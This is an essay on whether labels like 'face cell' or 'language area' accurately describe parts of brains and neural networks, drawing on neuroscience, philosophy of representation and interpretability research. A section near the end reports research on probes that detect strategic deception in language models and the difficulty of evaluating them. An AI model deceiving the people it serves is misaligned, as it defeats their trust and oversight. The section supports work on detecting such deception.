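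In a late layer, the number and size of the category-selective patches did not differ significantly from those in the brains of eight people. Without the penalty, no such patches formed. The penalty reduced object-recognition accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9% but shortened the connections that would be needed between layers. Animals may benefit from a similar trade-off.

Margalit and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty partly by comparing the network with brain data, so the match is only partly a prediction. The network also had patches for objects, which the human brains lacked. When they synthesised pictures to excite the face patches, these often contained round things resembling eyes. A cluster can therefore look like the FFA on a map while its label remains open to the same doubts as the label of a single face cell.

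If face cells were scattered evenly through the cortex, neither a scan nor a stroke would reveal a face area, even if each cell functioned exactly as it does now. But face cells don't need to be clustered to function. Removing scattered face units from Prince and colleagues' network caused selective losses, and so did suppressing the face cluster in AlKhamissi and colleagues' model.

Arranging units by position may still change how much influence some of them have. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a measure of the causal effect of 16 units chosen for a category rose from 1.68 to 2.79 with this kind of training. Single units did not become easier to label, and the 16 units were only 6.1% closer together than in an ordinary network. There were only three networks of each kind, and the increase in causal effect was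 not statistically significant when each network was counted as one case.

### Separate modules that share their work

Ngo hoped that groups of densely connected units would have separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested this in a small network with two modules of 25 units each. Each module saw a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but in principle each module could recognise its own digit and use only the parity (odd or even) of the other.

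Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the share of possible connections between the modules that were present. They calculated structural modularity with a standard formula:

Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

Q ranges from 0, when all the connections are present, to 0.5, when none are. With a tenth of the connections, Q is 0.41, a value researchers would usually consider very modular, yet the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained.

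The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate program to read each digit from a module's activity, removed a module to see which digit the network could no longer recognise, and changed one digit at a time to see how much a module's activity changed. These tests correspond roughly to decoding, ablation and recording. All three showed the same trend, so the weak specialisation was not an artefact of one measure.

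Several other conditions affected the result:

| Condition | Effect on specialisation |
|---|---|
| The two digits are often the same | Lower, because knowing one digit helps to predict the other |
| Few units, or few connections between modules | Higher, to a degree that depends on the design |
| Both modules see both digits | Lower, but small modules still specialise because neither can handle both digits alone |
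| A narrow layer between the modules and the answer | Higher, probably because the modules have to do more of the work |

The tiny network that reads digits shows that separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions, although it is very different from a visual cortex. Separate wiring isn't necessary for specialisation either, since the network that Dobs and colleagues trained specialised without it. An engineer looking for a module to remove would therefore have to test its function directly, even if the wiring made its boundaries obvious.

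How specialised a module appears also depends on when it is tested. When Béna and Goodman followed the modules step by step, specialisation changed as inputs arrived and the modules exchanged information. A module could deal mainly with its own digit at one moment and carry information about both digits a few steps later, so a label based on either moment alone would be incomplete. The same is true of face cells that change their tuning after 100 milliseconds.

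## Theory: when a functional label is a good abstraction

### Faces, or faces and sockets

Suppose a cell fires when a monkey sees a face and also when it sees a power socket. One neuroscientist might say the cell represents faces and responded to the socket by mistake. Another might say it represents "face or socket" and responded correctly both times. Both descriptions fit the recordings, and testing more sockets would not help to choose between them.

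Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and its best-known version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, it arises for any theory on which a mental state simply represents whatever causes it. If a fox in poor light triggers someone's "dog" state, then on such a theory that state represents dogs or foxes, and nobody could ever mistake a fox for a dog.

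Labels tell us almost nothing if the theory behind them leaves no room for mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, as edge-detecting cells do when they fire at the imaginary edges in a visual illusion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that machine-learning researchers often call any step between a network's input and output a representation. By that definition, every active unit represents something and can never misrepresent it.

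Interpretability researchers have met the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah wanted a definition of "feature" that would include a car detector but exclude a "car and cat detector", which seemed an arbitrary mixture. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units that make up a network's activity, but admitted this was fuzzy. This definition doesn't specify how to tell whether cars and cats belong to one unit or two.

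The standard example in philosophy comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from the fibres that connect a frog's eye to its brain. One kind of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. It responded equally well when the lighting changed or when the background was a moving picture of grass and flowers. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They named each kind of fibre after whatever excited it most, as many interpretability researchers now name units.

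A frog will also snap at a lead pellet that moves like a fly. A frog surrounded by food that doesn't move will starve, according to a passage from the same paper quoted in Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes*. If the fibres represent bugs, they misrepresent the pellet and fail to detect the motionless food, but neither case is an error if they represent small, dark, moving things.

### What evolution favoured

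Many philosophers try to solve the problem by asking what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is its function. A heart is therefore failing if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. If brain states have functions too, they can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several theories of this kind.

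Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a doorbell indicates a visitor only if it never rings without one, so it would stop indicating visitors if squirrels started ringing it. On his account, a brain state acquires its function during a period when it is perfectly reliable, and can misrepresent afterwards. This condition is hard for face cells to meet, because eye-like objects have presumably excited these cells for as long as the cells have existed.

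Dretske himself raised another difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The tiny magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Evolution favoured both functions, because the bacteria reached the mud by following the field.

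Ruth Millikan answers this by looking at the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed. On this theory, the fibres' signal represents frog food, and the pellet causes an error. The signal only has to be right often enough to be useful. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover, and the slap means danger even if many slaps are false alarms.

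Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes them notice and enjoy red, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's state represents the absence of predators rather than red. But a kimu would approach a group of predators if there were a red flag among them, and it may never have seen a predator. Millikan nonetheless accepts the implication. Karen Neander's rival theory holds that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system evolved to respond to, which is red for the kimu and something small, dark and moving for the frog. Her theory still allows for error, since a frog with certain brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

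The two theories support different labels for face cells. If later parts of the brain have used these cells to find other animals, Millikan's theory supports the label "face", and the response to an egg yolk is a false alarm. Neander's theory supports a label that describes the visible features that drive the cells, such as eye-like parts, so the response to the yolk is correct. Neander's kind of label is better for predicting what will excite a cell, while Millikan's is better for explaining why an animal has the cell.

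Fodor's own solution relies on an asymmetry between causes, not on history. Foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. This doesn't clearly help with face cells, because the same tuning to eye-like parts seems to produce the responses to yolks and part of the responses to faces, so neither response obviously depends on the other. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that nobody has found a convincing solution for the frog.

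### Training in place of evolution

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can come from natural selection, from helping an organism to persist, or from learning through feedback. Training is an obvious case of learning through feedback, so on this view an artificial network can have functions even though it did not evolve. The face filters in the network that Dobs and colleagues trained would then have the function of telling people apart, because training adjusted their weights to reduce errors in naming people.

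Suppose engineers train a network to answer "face" or "no face" on pictures that include sockets labelled "no face". When a response to a socket pushes the answer towards "face", the network's error increases, so training tends to weaken that response. If some of it remains, we have good reason to call it a mistake.

If the training pictures include no sockets, training never penalises the network for responding to them. One can still argue that responding to faces reduced the network's error and responding to sockets never did, just as the heart's pumping helped animals survive and its thumping did not. This argument rules out the label "face or socket" but not "eye-like parts", because the network may have reduced its error about faces by responding to eyes. The same ambiguity arises for the frog, which caught food by responding to small, dark, moving things.

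The function is less obvious when a network isn't trained specifically to recognise faces. Face-selective units in a network trained on ImageNet without labels later helped it recognise dog breeds and seat belts. Training had shaped these units to help tell photographs apart, so a human face may have mattered mainly as a clue to what else was in the picture.

Language models raise a similar question, because they are trained mostly to predict text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, uses Millikan's approach to argue that the numbers some models use to represent a word describe the contexts in which it appears. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a similar conclusion about features in models trained only to predict text. It argues that later training on people's judgements makes these features represent what people believe rather than the world itself. Coelho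 Mollo and Millière reply that training can select for states that track the world when success depends on more than the text, for instance when people reward a model for factual accuracy. They think predicting text alone may also select for such states in limited areas.

A feature's function affects what counts as an error. Suppose a feature responds to true claims and also to a myth repeated in thousands of documents. Its response to the myth is an error if its function is to track the truth, but not if its function is to track what documents tend to assert.

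The best-known objection to all these theories is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman would talk and act like Davidson, but the theories imply that his brain states would have no functions, and so would represent nothing, because he has no history of evolution or learning. Many people find this hard to believe. Defenders reply that a theory about actual minds need not match intuitions about impossible coincidences.

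A more realistic case is the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found in an untrained network. These units had never contributed to any success, so on a historical theory their response to a socket cannot be an error. That seems right, since nothing in the network used their activity. But if an untrained network happened to have the same weights as a trained one, the two would get the same result on every test. An engineer who could run every relevant test would therefore not need to know the history. In practice nobody can, and the training history helps to predict what a network will do in cases nobody has tested.

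### From a response back to its cause

A part's function is what it is for, but a researcher who sees the part become active usually wants to know whether a face is present this time. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack criticised reverse inference, a common way of answering such questions. Researchers would see activity in a brain region during a task, recall that earlier studies had linked the region to a mental process, and conclude that the task involved that process. This inference is safe only if little else activates the region.

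Suppose a part fires for 90% of faces and 5% of other images. The table shows what happens with 10,000 images.

| Share of images with a face | Faces that make it fire | Other images that make it fire | Chance of a face when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 4,500 / 4,750 = 95% |

The part responds in the same way in both rows, and only the number of faces differs. A response multiplies the odds of a face by 18 (90% divided by 5%), so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is still less than even. For a response to indicate a 95% chance of a face when only 1% of images contain one, the part would have to fire for no more than about one in 2,000 images without faces. Experiments in which half of the pictures are faces therefore make a part look far more informative than it would be where faces are rare.

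Poldrack used a database of published brain scans to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that a task involves language. If the chance that the task involved language was 50% beforehand, activity there raised it only to 69%. "Language area" may describe what Broca's area contributes to language, but activity there is weak evidence that someone is using language.

A label can be right about a part's function even when most of the part's responses are false alarms. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal benefits from a predator detector with many false alarms if a single miss could be fatal. On Millikan's theory, a part could represent faces even if only 15% of its responses were to faces. But someone who used the part to detect faces would be wrong most times it responded.

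### Detecting deception

AI developers want to be able to tell from a language model's internal activity when it is trying to mislead someone. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. A probe is a simple program that turns a model's activity into a score. When they set the score threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, their best probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They considered this promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

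Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but also 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. The probe could still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely, but a single flag would not prove that the model had lied.

Even this calculation assumes that the 95% and the 1% are correct. Such figures are easy to check for faces, because people can look at a photograph and see whether it contains one. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty they would need to test a detector. A false answer might be an honest mistake, a common misconception or part of a role the user asked the model to play. Calling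 it deceptive is a claim about the model's internal states, which the detector is supposed to reveal.

Researchers can produce clearer examples of deception by instructing a model to lie, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction instead of the deception. It might also respond to any text about lying. Flagging dialogue that the model writes for a dishonest character in a novel would be an error if the label is "the model is deceiving someone", but not if the label is "this text involves deceit". Researchers could not distinguish the two labels using a test without such fiction.

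*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tested lie detectors on more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone did not show whether the model had lied. The label "lie detector" may therefore be too broad for a detector that works on one kind of lie. The label "desperation" was similarly too broad for the features that Goel and colleagues tested.

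This is difficult partly because nobody has settled what counts as deception by an AI system. He et al. list questions about deception at each of Marr's three levels. They observe that most research has looked for the circuits involved, while questions at the computational level, such as how to define lying for an AI system and what would count as success or failure, remain relatively unexplored. Without answers to those questions, researchers can't say which of a detector's alarms are false.

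### Swapping activity to test a label

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by changing a part's activity and checking whether the effects fit the label. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, makes this test precise. The researcher writes a simple description of what the network does, with named variables such as "face present", and matches each variable to a part of the network. The description is accurate to the extent that changing a part has the effects expected, under the description, from changing the matching variable.

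Here is an invented example. A network in a doorbell camera is supposed to ring a bell if there is a face in view and someone is standing on the mat. One unit has an activity of 10 for faces, 8 for sockets and 0 for everything else. The network adds 10 if there is weight on the mat, and rings the bell if the total exceeds 15. The simple description is

bell rings = face present AND weight on the mat

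To test whether the unit stands for "face present", a researcher records its activity for one picture and inserts that activity while the network processes a picture of an empty porch with weight on the mat. If the activity came from a picture with a face, the bell should ring. The researcher does this 100 times.

| Source of the activity | Number of swaps | What the bell does | Prediction if the unit means "face" | Prediction if it means "face or socket" |
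|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 50 | Rings | Rings | Rings |
| Socket | 5 | Rings | Stays silent | Rings |
| Other object | 45 | Stays silent | Stays silent | Stays silent |

The label "face" predicts 95% of the results correctly, and "face or socket" predicts all of them. So causal abstraction doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because a researcher can keep adding exceptions to a label until the score is perfect. One safeguard is to choose the labels before testing new objects. If an egg yolk also makes the bell ring, "face or socket" gets that result wrong, and "eye-like parts" looks like a better label.

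*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting the pattern. The doorbell unit meets all three conditions for "face". It also meets them for "face or socket", since inserting the same pattern can make the network treat an empty porch as though it contained a face or a socket. The conditions exclude activity that the network ignores, but more than one label can meet them.

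### Near misses and mappings that are too flexible

No useful label will predict the result of every swap, so researchers have to accept an approximate match. But a label can score 95% and still fail on every input of one kind, as "face" does here on sockets. If a quarter of the swaps used sockets, the same label for the same unit would score only 75%. Easy cases can also inflate the score. With no weight on the mat, the bell stays silent whatever the unit does, so any label predicts correctly. If half of the original swaps were like this, "face" would score 97.5%.

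How much error is acceptable in a functional label depends on its purpose. A rough label may be enough to decide which units to study next, but a guarantee that a system is safe requires a much closer match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that researchers must choose how to measure precision. They also want an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps, because two methods can reach the same answers through different steps.

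Another weakness is in how researchers match variables to parts. "Face present" corresponds to one unit in the doorbell, but in a large network it may correspond to a pattern across thousands of units, so researchers often train a program to find the match. If that program is powerful enough, it can perform the computation that they attribute to the network, just as a decoder applied to the retina could perform the computation of the rest of the visual system.

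*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching an algorithm, even though they could not do the task it described. A high score is therefore informative only if the mapping is simple, or if the same kind of mapping fails on an untrained network.

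### The case against looking for nameable parts

Some researchers doubt that networks have parts worth naming. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting vast numbers of connections until their responses fit the world. They compare this to evolution, which produces animals suited to their surroundings without any understanding of why. On this view, a network doesn't need simple rules or features that people can interpret, because it can handle a new case by relating it to many similar ones.

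Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a regular wave, using only inputs between −5 and 5. The network accurately predicted new points within that range but failed outside it, where the wave's formula would still have worked. Anyone who searched the network for the wave would have found something resembling it, but the researchers argue that the network had not learned the formula and that the pattern was there because they had put it into the training data.

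Hasson and colleagues apply the same argument to FaceNet, a network that turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers. It was trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people to give similar numbers to photographs of the same person. They warn that studying those 128 numbers alone can mislead, because the structure among them largely reflects how faces vary in the world. They expect the same network would recognise East Asian faces poorly if it were trained only on Western ones. The label "recognises faces" would then be too broad, and "recognises faces like those in its training" would be better.

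This is a good reason to distrust labels outside the conditions in which researchers tested them, but a weaker reason to reject labels altogether. A network may still use a pattern that comes from its training data, and researchers can test this by changing the pattern. The face filters that Dobs and colleagues removed from their network passed this test, whether or not anyone can state the rule the filters follow. Hasson and colleagues also expected each unit to help encode many features of the world, but more recent work on language models has found that most units have one main function.

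Olah argues that researchers should break networks into parts because people have no other way to understand them. Networks and ordinary computer programs both have far too many possible inputs to test one by one, but programmers can understand a program because its memory consists of variables with separate meanings. Even if researchers need similar parts in networks, the argument doesn't show that networks have them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, an unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

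### Parts with several jobs

Other critics accept that parts have functions but doubt that each has only one. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson analysed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments from 11 areas of research, including vision, language, memory and emotion. A typical region of the cortex was active in experiments from nine of the 11 areas. He concluded that the brain constantly reuses old circuits for new purposes. He also distinguished what a region does, which may stay the same, from its many uses.

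If Anderson is right, a label should name the operation, not the task in which researchers first noticed it. "Compares the positions of parts" might be a better label than "recognises faces" if the same tissue also helped people read maps. The name "Donkey Kong transistor" was misleading for the same reason.

Daniel Burnston goes further in *A Contextualist Approach to Functional Localization in the Brain* (2016) and argues that even an area's operation can change with the situation. Burnston's main example is MT, a visual area that textbooks associate with motion. Its cells also carry information about depth, and stimulating them can change how far away a monkey judges something to be. Burnston proposes that researchers describe the function an area has in a particular context, and doubts that a single, more abstract function could cover every context and still be informative.

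An experiment by Syed Chowdhury and Gregory DeAngelis (2008) shows how far a part's role can change. They trained monkeys to judge whether dots were near or far, and found that temporarily silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' performance. After the monkeys had learned to make much finer judgements of depth, silencing MT no longer impaired the original task, although the cells' tuning to depth had not changed. A label based on the effects of silencing would therefore have stopped being true after the training, even though a label based on recordings would have stayed the same.

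However, a label that needs another context for every new task becomes a list of results and no longer predicts the next one. A context is worth including if it also improves predictions for cases that weren't used to identify it. For face cells, the time since a picture appeared is worth including because it predicts how their tuning will change for new faces.

### In defence of labels

Kanwisher's main reply is that evidence of reuse often comes from blurred measurements. Anderson's regions were large, and averaging scans from many people blurs together areas whose positions vary from person to person. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher located the language regions in each volunteer separately, then tested those regions with arithmetic, working memory, mental control and music. Most of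 the regions showed little or no response. The finer scans that separated face tissue from body tissue also support Kanwisher's reply. But these findings don't answer Burnston's argument, because a region that doesn't respond to music can still do different things with different sentences.

Another defence is that a label can explain properties that nobody designed into the system. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (2023), Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues examined why people find upside-down faces so hard to recognise. Networks trained to identify people had the same difficulty, but networks trained on objects did not, even when they had also learned to detect faces. The label "learned to tell faces apart" therefore predicts an effect that "responds to faces" does not. But a network trained to tell cars apart had similar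 trouble with upside-down cars, so the operation need not be unique to faces, even in a system that uses it only for them.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend a more abstract kind of description in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, a pair of papers published in 2024. No two animals have identical brains, so any account of "the" monkey brain already leaves out the details in which monkeys differ. Cao and Yamins propose that the mapping between a network and a brain should similarly be no more flexible than it must be to match one animal's brain to another's. This limit is principled, but researchers can apply it only when they have several brains of the same kind to compare.

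Cao and Yamins also answer part of the argument from direct fit. Like Hasson and colleagues, they think a network's task, design and training can explain it even if its individual units have no simple names. They add that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both master a hard task are more likely to work in similar ways. Telling thousands of people apart is harder than detecting a face. If Cao and Yamins are right, two parts labelled "identifies faces" are therefore more likely to share a method than two labelled "detects faces".
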